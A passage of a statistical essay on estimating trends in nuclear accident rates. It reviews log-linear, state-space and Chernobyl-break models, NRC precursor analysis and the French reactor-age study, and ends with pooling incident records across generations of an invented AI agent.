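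In the log-linear model, the accident rate falls by 10.9% a year (95% interval 6% to 16%), which halves it every six years. Before Fukushima, the model's estimated chance of a core melt in 2011 was 1 in 240. Including the accident more than tripled that estimate. The new estimate is still very uncertain, because 2011 is 34 years after the average date of the ten accidents. The variance formula used for the three generations of the AI agent gives an approximate interval of 0.04 to 2.4 per 10,000 reactor-years. This interval includes the simple estimate of 1.8 for the years after 1986 but not the constant-rate estimate of 6.7.

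### The state-space estimate

The state-space model multiplies the weight of past accidents and exposure by a constant factor each year. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated this factor at 0.814, so the weight halves about every 3.4 years. An accident from ten years ago counts as 0.13 of a new one, and an accident from 22 years ago as 0.01.

A weight of 1 would mean a constant rate, and they reject it firmly (p = 0.00000015). They conclude that nuclear accidents are not independent of each other. The test doesn't show that, because their state-space model has no trend. If accidents were independent and their rate fell over the decades, recent years would predict the next year better than older ones, and the estimated weight would still be below 1.

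The reported rates are also hard to reproduce. With 433 reactors, the discounted exposure settles where each year's addition balances the discount, at 433/(1 − 0.814), or about 2,330 reactor-years. By 2010 the discounted count of accidents has shrunk to 0.025, more than half of it from Greifswald. The next year Fukushima adds one:

2010: 0.025/2,330 = 0.11 per 10,000 reactor-years

2011: (0.814 × 0.025 + 1)/2,330 = 4.4 per 10,000 reactor-years

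The recalculated rate rises 41-fold, close to the 44-fold rise in the table, but both recalculated rates are only about a quarter of the reported ones. The reported rate of 19.5 would mean 0.85 core melts a year worldwide, when there had been ten in half a century. It is also above the 95% interval of the recalculated estimate, which runs from about 0.1 to 16.

One possible reason appears in slides from the following year, *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2013), where the update formula divides the old exposure by the current number of reactors. This removes almost all past exposure, leaving about 434 reactor-years, and gives a rate after Fukushima of 23.5 per 10,000. That is much closer to 19.5 but does not match it, so the explanation remains a guess.

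The journal version, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, extends the data to 2012 and compares three definitions of an accident. The state-space model again gives a larger increase in accident probability than the classic Poisson models, but the abstract has no figures that would establish how high that probability is.

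The size of the jump depends mostly on how long the quiet period lasted, so it could differ even if the reactors were equally safe. The estimate falls by 18.6% in any year without an accident if the fleet stays the same size. If the Fukushima accident had happened in 2000, the same model would have multiplied the rate by about 5.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque defend a large increase on other grounds. Researchers had documented waves higher than ten metres in the area by the 1980s, and both the plant's operator and the Japanese regulator ignored the finding. Other plants may also be in hazardous places with weak regulators. This is a good reason to raise the estimate for such plants, but the model doesn't use this engineering and political evidence. Its estimate would have risen just as much after a freak accident that had no bearing on other plants.

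### Lists with more accidents

Ten core melts are too few to show the shape of a decline, so researchers have also looked for trends in lesser accidents. Rose and Sweeting removed events unrelated to power generation from their two lists, then fitted a separate trend to each list.

The Guardian's list has 16 events at level 2 or above on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 1 (anomaly) to 7 (major accident). An analysis of these events found no detectable learning (p = 0.78). The best-fitting rate falls slightly, from 12 to 9 per 10,000 reactor-years, but the standard error is so large that the data are consistent with anything from an 84% fall to almost a fourfold rise. Starting the record in 1958 removes a single accident, from 1957, and turns the estimated fall into a rise.

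In Sovacool's longer list, the rate fell from 100 per 10,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 40 in 2010, and the trend is statistically significant (p = 0.029). The Bayesian interval for the rate of learning corresponds to a fall of between 13% and 79% over that period. That whole range is consistent with the Guardian's shorter list, which has too few events to reveal a fall of this size.

The fall is also modest compared with the growth in operating experience. Between 1963 and 2010, the world's total operating experience grew from 96 to 14,704 reactor-years, more than 150-fold, while the accident rate fell by a factor of 2.5.

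The American data are a problem for this result. In most countries, Sovacool's list has roughly 37 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate the United States would have had about 15 accidents, but the list has 54. Rose and Sweeting can't tell whether American reactors had more accidents or whether American accidents were easier to find. Since more than half the listed accidents are American, a change in how the United States reports accidents could produce much of the worldwide trend without any change in safety.

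They also tested the yearly totals for overdispersion, to check whether reactors differ in safety. They found no overdispersion and took this as support for their assumption that all reactors have the same accident rate. But the test can't detect fixed differences between reactors, because a sum of independent Poisson counts is itself Poisson, even if one reactor's accident rate is a hundred times another's.

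### A break at Chernobyl

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, measured accidents by their cost. For each of 174 events, they added up property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output and other losses, counting each death as $6 million. Small events often go unreported, so they estimated the trend using only events that cost at least $20 million in 2013 dollars.

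A single log-linear trend fitted to 1970–2014 shows the accident rate falling by 4.8% a year. The fit improves if the trend breaks at Chernobyl, with one line before April 1986 and another after it. The Akaike information criterion measures how closely a model fits, with a penalty for each extra parameter, and lower scores are better. The broken trend scores 159 and the single trend 165, which favours the break by about 20 to 1. However, the Chernobyl date was examined after the trend was found to depend on the starting year, so one could fairly count the date as another parameter. That reduces the advantage to about 7 to 1.

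At the break the fitted rate drops from 98 to 41 per 10,000 reactor-years. Neither line's slope is statistically significant. After Chernobyl the estimated fall is 1.5% a year, with an interval from a 5.3% fall to a 2.4% rise. The interval includes the single trend's fall of 4.8% a year, so the data can't show whether improvement stopped in 1986 or continued at the old pace.

The same researchers, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, are more definite in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), a later summary of 216 events. They put the rate at about 30 per 10,000 reactor-years, stable since the late 1980s, and call Chernobyl a catalyst for change. The timing is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because Three Mile Island had already led to full control-room simulators, new emergency instructions and plant-specific risk models, and improvements like these take years to spread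 through an industry.

The American puzzle appears in their data too. From 1980 to 2014, North America had 74 of these costly events per 10,000 reactor-years and Western Europe had 25. Better reporting is a less likely explanation here, because an accident costing $20 million is hard to hide. The events also include accidents at fuel plants and waste sites, while the exposure counts only reactors, so a safer fuel industry would lower the rate even if reactors became no safer.

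### Why the estimates differ

The studies look less contradictory when their trends are in the same units, so the table converts Rose and Sweeting's trend into a yearly figure for a fleet of 430 reactors.

| Study | Events counted | Trend | Latest fitted rate per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, log-linear | Core melts | Falls 10.9% a year | 0.32 (2011) |
| Rose and Sweeting, Guardian list | Level 2 or above | None detectable | 10 (constant) |
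| Rose and Sweeting, Sovacool list | A death or over $50,000 of damage | Falls 2.3% a year | 40 (2010) |
| Wheatley and colleagues, single trend | At least $20 million | Falls 4.8% a year | 18 (2014) |
| Wheatley and colleagues, break in 1986 | At least $20 million | Drops in 1986, then falls 1.5% a year | 27 (2014) |

Most of the gap in the last column comes from the definition of an accident, since any list of lesser accidents will be longer than a list of core melts. The definition can also change the trend. The rate of core melts may really have fallen faster than the rate of small accidents, or records of small accidents may have become more complete over time, which would hide part of the improvement. Even for core melts, the count before 1970 depends on whether experimental reactors are included.

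The starting year matters because the early accident rates were high and are based on very little operating experience. Two of Cochran's ten core melts happened before the world had accumulated 100 reactor-years. Wheatley and colleagues start in 1970, so they leave out that period. They still found a clear decline when they tried later starting years up to about 1985, but it faded after that.

Measuring time in calendar years or in cumulative reactor-years has a similar effect. The fleet has hardly grown since the late 1980s, so reactor-years have accumulated at a nearly steady rate since then. But the years before 1964 are a noticeable part of the calendar record and less than 1% of all reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting measured time in reactor-years, which left almost no time for learning in that early period, so they had to add a separate, faster phase of learning. A log-linear trend in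 calendar years needs no such phase, but a few early accidents can steepen the whole line.

In June 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche argued in a French newspaper that a major accident in Europe within thirty years was a statistical certainty. They divided four destroyed reactors, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, by 14,000 reactor-years. Multiplying this rate by 30 years and Europe's 143 reactors gives 1.2, which they read as a probability above 100%. But 1.2 is the expected number of accidents, and by the Poisson formula it corresponds to a 71% chance of at least one. Counting Fukushima as one accident lowers the chance to 46%. Both figures assume that reactors are no safer than they were in the 1960s.

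Other counts also vary. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, count 12 core melts since 1955, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque count ten, and the book chapter *General Conclusions* uses 11. These differences matter little for the long-run average, but counting three melts at Fukushima instead of one raises Cochran's total since 1986 from two to four, which doubles the estimate of the recent rate.

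### Fewer accidents, but larger ones

Risk may not fall with the accident rate, because the accidents that remain may do more damage. Wheatley and colleagues found that the distribution of costs changed around 1980, shortly after Three Mile Island. Among events that cost at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the largest events became much more costly. The costliest before 1980 was an $8 billion accident at Rocky Flats, an American plutonium plant. Chernobyl, at $32 billion in their data, and Fukushima, at $166 billion, came later.

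They describe the costs since 1980 with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of accidents costing more than x is proportional to x^(−0.55). Accidents that cost ten times as much are then only about 3.5 times rarer. With an exponent this small the average cost is infinite, so any finite average depends on an assumed maximum cost, which past accidents can't establish. If nothing can cost more than Fukushima, the expected cost is about $1.5 billion a year worldwide. It is about $5.4 billion if the maximum is ten times higher and $20 billion if it is a hundred times higher.

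The drop in the median cost may be partly due to changes in reporting, as the researchers acknowledge. If the industry reported more of its smaller accidents after Three Mile Island, the median would have dropped even if accidents were as costly as before.

The evidence for a change in the most costly accidents comes from very few events. Before 1980 there were 44 events above the threshold. If their costs had followed the later Pareto distribution, there would be about a 19% chance that none exceeded the cost of the Rocky Flats accident. So a Fukushima-sized accident may already have been possible before 1980, even though none had happened. The cost estimates are also disputed. Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, notes that Belarus alone put its losses from Chernobyl over 30 years at $235 billion, seven times the total that Wheatley and colleagues used.

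Radiation releases show a similar pattern. The four largest, from Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the Soviet site at Kyshtym, form a cluster far above the sizes expected from the smaller releases (p = 0.04). The researchers call such outliers dragon-kings and suggest that beyond a certain point an accident runs out of control. If so, measures that prevent small accidents may do little about the worst ones.

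Forecasts of the next disaster are correspondingly uncertain. The 2015 version gives a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. The journal version, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, changes the period to between 60 and 150 years. Their 2016 newsletter article, *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, puts the standard error of such estimates at about 50%.

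### Comparison with calculated probabilities

Probabilistic risk assessments usually give lower accident rates than the historical record, and their results depend on which chains of failures they include. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. But if a flood disables all three power sources once in a thousand years, the true risk is about a hundred times higher.

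The first large American study, in 1975, put the core-melt rate at 0.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. The 1990 study of five plants gave an average of 0.89, and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, reported about 0.2 for US plants in 2008. The historical average is higher, at 2.7 on Rose and Sweeting's count and 6.7 on Cochran's. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) uses a cautious calculated rate of 1 per 10,000 reactor-years. That rate implies about one core-damage event in the history of nuclear power, but there have been three to five.

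The four core melts that Rose and Sweeting count are stronger evidence against some calculated rates than others. If core melts occurred at a rate of 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, there would be a 6% chance of at least four. At 0.2 per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000. But the lower rate was calculated for American plants in the 2000s, not for Chernobyl or reactors of the 1960s.

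American commercial plants had one core melt, at Three Mile Island, in 3,731 reactor-years. The 1975 estimate gives a 17% chance of at least one in that time, and the 1990 estimate gives 28%. If the partial melt at the Fermi 1 demonstration reactor in Michigan also counts, the chances of at least two are 2% and 4%. The 1990 estimate predicts about one core melt worldwide since 1986, and there were one or two, depending on the list. So the recent record doesn't clearly contradict the less optimistic assessments, but it contains too few accidents to confirm them.

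Wheatley and colleagues report a different reply from specialists in risk assessment, who argue that critics ignore the limited scope of most assessments, which often cover only normal operation or only faults that begin inside the plant. Lévêque gives the example of the French utility EDF, whose first studies, in the late 1980s, estimated the core-melt rate at 0.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. More detailed studies later lowered the estimate to 0.05, but neither set included earthquakes or floods.

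The reply is fair to the method and explains part of the gap. It also means that the published figure is not the probability of a core melt. Because it leaves out tsunamis, readers can't use it to estimate the chance of another Fukushima. Bizet and Lévêque add that assessments assume operators and regulators enforce the safety rules, which they did not do at Fukushima. In their view, engineers designed the method mainly to find a plant's weak points rather than to calculate a single overall probability.

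For the same reasons, a drop in the calculated rate is poor evidence that accidents have become rarer. EDF's estimate fell tenfold because its engineers studied the reactors in more detail. The reactors may also have improved, but the two figures can't show whether they did.

### Since Fukushima

Wheatley and colleagues, whose data end in 2014, say it was too early to measure the effect of the reforms after Fukushima. If the reforms halved the rate of accidents costing at least $20 million, from 30 to 15 per 10,000 reactor-years, the change would take a long time to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% error rate, an analyst needs a period in which the old rate would have produced about 20 accidents. With 388 reactors running, that takes 17 years, even if she knows the old rate exactly.

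She would have to wait much longer for core melts. At the post-1986 rate of 1.8 core melts per 10,000 reactor-years, 430 reactors would take about 260 years to produce 20, and hardly any of today's reactors will still be running by then.

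## Can frequent minor events reveal the trend in rare accidents?

Smaller faults are far more common than core melts, so analysts track them and assume that a stable fraction become severe accidents:

severe rate = minor rate × escalation probability

The escalation probability is the chance that a minor event develops into a severe accident. If it stays constant, the severe rate changes by the same percentage as the minor rate, and an analyst can detect the change much sooner in the minor events. American reactors have recently had about seven precursors a year (lesser events that could have become severe accidents had more gone wrong). At that frequency, an analyst could detect a halving of the precursor rate in less than three years, compared with about 260 years for core melts.

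But the escalation probability can change too. Suppose a fleet has 200 minor events a year and 1 in 1,000 becomes severe, or 0.2 a year. The operators then halve the minor events to 100 a year, but the escalation probability triples to 3 in 1,000. The severe accident rate is now 0.3 a year, 50% higher than before. An analyst who watched only the minor events would report that safety had doubled. She could hardly detect the error from the accident record, because ten years at the new rate would produce about three severe accidents instead of two.

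The escalation probability is likely to change whenever a safety programme works better on some faults than on others. If the 100 events that disappeared could never have become severe, the severe rate stays at 0.2 and the escalation probability doubles. It can also rise if backup equipment deteriorates or staff get less practice with emergencies. Nuclear accidents may have followed this pattern after 1980, when the typical accident became cheaper but the largest became more costly.

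### How an event becomes a precursor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates a separate escalation probability for each event. A committee reviewing the first large American risk study recommended this kind of precursor analysis in 1978. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the Three Mile Island accident the following year (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2020).

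Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, screens the reports for signs of risk, such as a loss of outside power or a failed safety system, and discards about 85% of them. An NRC analyst reviews the rest. If a simple check can't settle the matter, she enters the failures into a probabilistic risk assessment of that plant.

If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, she treats the disturbance as certain and calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that enough other safeguards would also fail for the core to be damaged. If equipment was broken but was never needed, she calculates how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a plant's model gives 10 core melts per million years normally and 30 with one emergency generator out of order.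 A generator that is broken for 96 days, or 0.26 years, adds 20 × 0.26, or about 5 in a million.

An event normally counts as a precursor if its calculated risk is at least one in a million. The NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls a precursor "important" at one in 10,000 or higher and "significant" at one in 1,000 or higher. For disturbances, some plants have a higher threshold, equal to the calculated risk when a plant permanently loses its normal cooling but all its safety equipment works. This keeps routine shutdowns from counting as precursors.

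It also means that a riskier event can be left out while a less risky one counts. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a million and was left out because that plant's threshold was 18 in a million. In July a loss of outside power at South Texas scored 4 in a million and counted as a precursor. Someone who wants to add up risk needs the scores as well as the count of precursors.

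### The American trend

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) identifies ten precursors in 2024, nine from 165 event reports and one from an inspection. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began.

The NRC tests the yearly counts against a constant rate and calls a trend significant if the p-value is 0.05 or less. For all precursors over the decade, the p-value was 0.6. Of the nine groups tested, only precursors at boiling-water reactors had a significant trend, a decrease with a p-value of 0.05. Nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of producing at least one such result even if there were no real trends. The groups overlap, so the true chance is somewhat different, but a single borderline result among nine is weak evidence of a trend.

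The NRC's trend test isn't sensitive enough to justify taking the absence of significant increases as a sign that plants are keeping their risk flat or reducing it, as the agency does. With 74 precursors spread evenly over ten years, the estimated yearly change has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a trend would have to be about 8% a year to reach significance. A rate rising that fast would double between the first year and the last.

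Clustering weakens the evidence further. If one event affects several reactors at a site, the NRC counts it once for each reactor. One faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania therefore accounts for two of the ten precursors in 2024.

The trend also depends on the years chosen. In its report for 2016, the NRC found no significant trends over the previous ten years. Over a 20-year period, it found an increase in precursors at boiling-water reactors, largely because counts had been low in the late 1990s and early 2000s. A few years later, the NRC found ten-year decreases in all precursors and in most subgroups. By 2024, the overall decrease was no longer significant, and the trend for boiling-water reactors was downward.

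Adding up the scores instead of counting events accounts for severity, but the total then depends on very few events. Two of the decade's 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total precursor risk. Under a Poisson process, the standard error of that total is at least 46% of its value, which makes it about as uncertain as a count of five accidents. The standard error of the precursor count is only 12%, but the count mostly reflects events that carry little risk. The NRC found no trend in the yearly risk index either (p = 0.7).

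### Trends in plant events and equipment failures

Idaho National Laboratory also fits trends to particular kinds of event, such as fires, losses of outside power and equipment failures. Idaho National Laboratory's *Overview and Reference Document for Operational Experience Results and Databases Trending* (2016) describes the method. For rates, it uses a log-linear trend, which requires the logarithm of each year's rate. A year without events would have a rate of zero, which has no logarithm, so the laboratory first adjusts every year with a weak Gamma prior:

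adjusted rate = (f + 0.5) / (T + 0.5/μ)

Here f is the year's count, T is its exposure and μ is the average rate over all the years. The prior is equivalent to half an event at the average rate. If four years have 3, 1, 1 and 0 events in 100 reactor-years each, the adjusted rates are 2.6, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.4 per 100 reactor-years. The laboratory then fits a straight line to the logarithms of these rates, giving less weight to the more uncertain years, and tests whether the slope could be zero.

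The prior pulls each year's estimate towards an average that assumes no trend, so it flattens the slope. In this example, the prior supplies 27% of the weight in each estimate. With ten times as many events it would supply about 4%, so the flattening matters mostly for rare events.

For some measures, such as the share of time equipment is out of service, the laboratory fits two curves and reports the one with the lower p-value. This raises the chance of a false alarm above the nominal 5%, but probably only slightly, because the two curves are usually similar.

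Analysts must also choose a baseline period, the years from which they estimate the current rate. In a study of emergency power systems at 93 American reactors, Idaho National Laboratory gave yearly estimates from 1998 to 2024 but fitted trends only to the last ten years. A fixed window gives the years inside it a discount weight of 1 and earlier years a weight of 0. This is easy to apply, but the ten-year cutoff is not based on any change in safety.

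An analyst could instead extend the baseline backwards until a test rejects a constant rate. When events are rare, this tends to include years when the rate was different. Suppose the rate fell from two events a year to one a year ten years ago, and the counts match those rates exactly. The last ten years then have 10 events, and the five years before them also have 10. If the rate had been constant, at least half of the 20 events would fall in those five older years about 9% of the time, so a test at the 5% level would not reject a constant rate. The analyst would keep the older years and estimate 1.33 events a year, a third above the current rate. A known change in equipment or regulation is a better starting point for the baseline.

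### Events that cannot go unreported

For *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?*, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) had data on far more events, the 19,575 safety events that the utility EDF reported at France's 58 reactors from 1973 to 2015. They analysed only the reports from 1997 onwards, because earlier descriptions were incomplete and the reporting rules had changed. That still left about 700 reports a year, or roughly one per reactor per month.

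The yearly number of reports rose over the period. Reactors may have become less safe, but staff may also have become better at finding faults, or the regulator may have asked for more reports. To separate these explanations, Bizet and colleagues looked at automatic shutdowns and unplanned uses of a reactor's emergency safeguards, which operators can hardly miss or hide. The grid operator sees an automatic shutdown as a loss of electricity, and inspectors closely check unplanned uses of the safeguards. An average reactor had 1.1 automatic shutdowns and 0.4 safeguard events a year, compared with 12.3 reported events of all kinds.

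The average number of automatic shutdowns fell while total reports rose. Anyone who judged the fleet by total reports would have concluded that safety was declining, but automatic shutdowns, the more reliable measure, do not support this.

Automatic shutdowns are an imperfect measure of severe risk. The NRC leaves routine ones out of its precursor count because they rarely bring a plant close to core damage. Shutdowns also cost the operator money, so managers have a reason to prevent them even when doing so doesn't improve safety. Bizet and colleagues included safeguard events partly to check that their results did not depend on this incentive.

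### Age, calendar year and start year

To find out whether reactors become less safe as they age, an analyst has to separate ageing from industry-wide progress and from differences between older and newer reactors. The trouble is that

age = calendar year − start year

Any two of a reactor's age, the calendar year and its start year determine the third. Suppose the logarithm of the shutdown rate is a × age + p × year + s × start year. Adding any number c to a and s, and subtracting it from p, changes the formula by c × (age − year + start year), which is always zero. An unlimited number of explanations therefore fit the data equally well. For example, a reactor's shutdown rate may fall by 4% a year because its staff are learning, or because the whole industry is improving by 10% a year while ageing raises the rate by nearly 7% a year. Statisticians call this the age-period-cohort problem,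 and collecting more data does not solve it.

Two of the French regressions illustrate this for the 900-megawatt reactors, the oldest and smallest group. The first ignores differences between power stations within the group. It estimates that shutdowns rise by 9% with each year of age, while the calendar effect lowers them by 88% between 1997 and 2015. The second gives each station its own baseline. It estimates an age effect of about 4% a year and a calendar reduction of 75%, neither statistically significant. For a reactor that ran throughout and so aged 18 years, the combined effects imply a 43% fall in shutdowns in the first regression and a 44% fall in the second. The overall improvement is almost the same in both, but they differ in how much of the change they attribute to ageing.

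Choosing between them requires an extra assumption. Bizet and colleagues assume that reactors at the same station share all the lasting characteristics that matter, such as design, location and management. Reactors at a station started at different times, so comparing them in the same year should show the effect of age. The assumption would fail if builders learned from the first reactor and made the next one safer, because the older reactor would then look worse for a reason unrelated to ageing. The researchers checked this and found that the first reactor at a station did not have significantly more shutdowns than the others. But the age differences within a station are small, so even a minor difference in construction could distort the result.

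### What the French study found

Bizet and colleagues' main finding is that safety improves with age. They report that automatic shutdowns fall by an average of 42% with each decade of operation, but this is the estimate for a single station, Belleville, the reference station in their regression. A simple average of the estimates for all 19 stations is a fall of about 11% per decade. Bizet and colleagues suggest that the major refurbishments every ten years may explain the fall in shutdowns.

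The separate results for each station vary widely. The table counts the stations where the effect of age was significant at the 5% level.

| Type of event | Fell with age | Rose with age | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdowns | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Use of emergency safeguards | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| All reported events | 10 | 1 | 8 |

Safeguard events give the most consistent evidence of improvement. Their statistical significance is probably overstated, though, because the standard errors rely on variation between stations and each of these estimates comes from a single station.

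Bizet and colleagues also argue that reporting habits distort the full set of events, because results for the full set differ from those for the two reliably reported kinds. This comparison again relies on Belleville, the only station where total reports rose significantly with age, by 20% per decade. Ten other stations had significant decreases. Over calendar time, reports rose while shutdowns fell, which is better evidence of a reporting effect.

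They then tested for a "bathtub" pattern, in which faults become rarer while staff learn and more common again as equipment wears out. For Belleville, the fitted curve is lowest at about 18 years. They say the pattern holds at most stations, but for shutdowns both the fall and the rise are significant at only nine of the 19. At those nine, the lowest point ranges from about 10 to 27 years, so the study gives little support for a single age limit for all reactors. The researchers also argue against one because stations differ so much.

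The newest and largest reactors, at 1,450 megawatts, reported more events than the 900-megawatt group. The regulator attributes this to their complexity, which caused many problems in their early years. But within the 900-megawatt group, the oldest design had the most reports. These comparisons use all reported events, so they may partly reflect differences in reporting. The main regressions can't measure the effect of design, because every station has reactors of only one design and the station's baseline absorbs any such effect.

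### Missing reports and missing accident sequences

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that staff detect and report. If events fall from 100 to 80 a year while that share rises from 50% to 80%, reports rise from 50 to 64. The record then appears to show safety worsening by 28% when it has improved by 20%. Public databases of AI incidents have the same weakness.

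Differences between countries can be even larger. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) compiles about 900 events from regulators and other sources. North America has 55% of the power-plant events that mattered for core safety but only 29% of the world's reactor-years, while Northern and Western Europe has 23% of the events and 37% of the reactor-years. North America's rate per reactor-year is three times as high, but the researchers note that American reporting is unusually open.

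Severity ratings can miss a rise in the probability that a minor event escalates. The International Nuclear Event Scale caps near misses at level 3, however close they came to disaster. Each level represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity, so Wheatley and colleagues calculate that a 10% chance of a level 7 accident should count as level 6. Researchers also disagree about which events were accidents and which were precursors. Cochran lists Greifswald in 1989 as one of two core melts after Chernobyl, but Wheatley and colleagues say its fuel overheated without melting.

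The NRC's scores avoid the cap, but they depend on the plant models. Citing a 2010 NRC report, Wheatley and colleagues say that the plants' own risk assessments left out 30% of the non-negligible American precursors between 2000 and 2010. The NRC uses precursors to improve its models, since analysts can add a missing sequence of failures once an event reveals it. The same fault may then receive a different score in a later year, so part of any long-term trend may come from changes in the models. A sequence that nobody has recognised appears in neither the models nor the precursor count.

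Precursors can be useful even when there are too few of them to show a trend. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the same kind of failure contributed to the Three Mile Island accident two years later. In 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and cut some of its outside power. Wheatley and colleagues call this event a forerunner of Fukushima. The Blayais flood was rated only level 2, and one flood is almost no evidence of whether floods are becoming more common, but it led France to strengthen its flood protection rules.

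## When can records from different generations be pooled?

An analyst can count precursors to get more events from her current system. She can also use serious incidents from earlier generations, but how far she can do so depends on what she knew about the generations before she looked at their counts.

### Exchangeability

A set of quantities is exchangeable for someone if relabelling them would not change what she believes about them. Suppose a factory builds three copies of a machine and numbers them 1 to 3. Before any has run, an engineer has no reason to expect more incidents from one copy than from another, so the copies' incident rates are exchangeable for her. The rates may still turn out to be very different, but she could not have said in advance which copy was likely to have the highest.

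Successive generations usually fail this condition. If the manufacturer fixed known faults between generations 1 and 2, the analyst expects generation 2 to have the lower rate, so swapping the labels would change her expectations. The counts can't show whether the condition holds, because it concerns what she knew before seeing them. Three exchangeable rates will fall in decreasing order one time in six, so the observed rates of 6, 3 and 2 per million don't rule out exchangeability. Three equal rates wouldn't establish it either.

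Complete pooling assumes that every hour of operation is exchangeable with every other, whichever generation of system was running, so there is only one rate to estimate. *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference* (2015) describes a weaker assumption for data that come in groups, such as voters of different ages. Members are exchangeable within a group but not across groups, and the groups' own parameters are exchangeable with each other. Each group then has its own rate, but the estimate for a group with few observations can also use data from the other groups.

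Even the weaker assumption is wrong when the groups have a meaningful order. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) gives the example of experiments at different drug doses, where the prior should treat two experiments as similar if their doses are close. *Local Exchangeability* (2019) applies the same idea to dates. Documents published years apart are not exchangeable, but swapping two published a day apart would hardly matter. By this reasoning, records from generation 2 are better evidence about generation 3 than records from generation 1 are.

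An analyst who knows that safety has improved therefore can't treat the generations as exchangeable. Their deviations from the trend may still be exchangeable, though, because once she has allowed for the trend, she may have no idea which generations will turn out slightly better or worse than it.

### Testing whether the rates are equal

Complete pooling gave the invented AI agent a rate of 3.8 incidents per million agent-hours. Analysts often run a homogeneity test before they report such a figure. Idaho National Laboratory's *Pooling*, a help page for its reliability software, sets out the usual one. It compares each observed count n with the count e that a common rate would predict:

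χ² = Σ (n − e)² / e

At 3.83 per million, the expected counts are 7.7, 11.5 and 3.8, and the observed counts are 12, 9 and 2. The three terms are 2.4, 0.5 and 0.9, which add up to 3.9. Three counts and one estimated rate leave two degrees of freedom, so the p-value is about 0.14. The records pass by the usual 5% rule, although the estimated rate for generation 1 is three times that for generation 3. The software shows a warning when an expected count is below 1, because the approximation is then poor. All three exceed 1, so she would see no warning.

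The chi-squared test ignores the order of the generations, and Idaho National Laboratory advises that a trend test may be better suited to differences between time periods. The Laplace test works here with generations in place of dates. If generation 1 counts as step 0, the average step is 0.57 for incidents and 0.83 for hours of operation. The difference is 1.87 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.06. The Laplace test does better here because it tests only for a steady change, while the chi-squared test covers differences of any kind.

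As with the NRC's precursor counts, failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. If the rate really falls by 46% per generation, as in the fitted log-linear trend, the chi-squared test would miss the fall about 60% of the time and the trend test slightly more than half the time. With ten times as many incidents and hours, the same three rates would give a chi-squared statistic of 39 and a p-value below one in a hundred million.

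An analyst who pools whenever the test fails to reject is therefore most likely to pool when she has the least evidence for pooling. If the log-linear trend is correct, generation 3's true rate is 1.7 per million, but the pooled estimate averages 3.8, and the pooled 95% interval would contain the true rate only 12% of the time.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling gives each generation its own rate and assumes that the rates come from a common population. If the population has a Gamma distribution, equivalent to observing *a* events in exposure *b*, the arithmetic is the same as for a Gamma prior.

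If the distribution of rates across generations carries as much weight as a record of 4 events in 1 million hours, it has a mean of 4 per million hours and a standard deviation of 2. Generation 3's estimate then rises from 2 to (4 + 2)/(1 + 1), or 3.0 per million hours, with a 95% range of 1.1 to 5.8. Generation 1's estimate falls from 6 to 5.3, and generation 2's rises from 3 to 3.25. Generation 3's estimate moves furthest because it has the shortest record.

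This is sensible for three copies of one machine, where an unusually low rate is probably partly luck. With successive generations, it pulls the newest system's estimated rate up towards the rates of systems the manufacturer has already replaced. The forecast for generation 4 is even odder, because the model treats that generation as another draw from the population. Its expected rate is therefore 4 per million, twice the observed rate of generation 3 and four times the log-linear forecast.

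In an empirical Bayes analysis, the analyst estimates the population's parameters, a and b, from the same records and then treats them as known. Three generations are too few to justify this. Maximum likelihood gives a population with a standard deviation of 0.7 per million hours, which pools the records almost completely and gives an estimate of 3.6 for generation 3. Matching the population's variance to the chi-squared statistic gives a standard deviation of 1.4 and an estimate of 3.2. The record is two thirds as probable under the population equivalent to 4 events in 1 million hours as under the best-fitting one, so the data are weak evidence for choosing between them.

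Treating the estimated population as known also makes the interval too narrow. The maximum-likelihood fit gives an interval of 2.5 to 4.9, which is narrower even than the interval from complete pooling. A full hierarchical model avoids this by giving a and b their own prior, so that the estimate for each generation includes the uncertainty about the population.

### A trend with exchangeable deviations

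The analyst can keep the benefits of partial pooling without treating the generations as equals. She lets each rate depart from a log-linear trend by a random amount:

log λ_g = α + βg + ε_g, where ε_g has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

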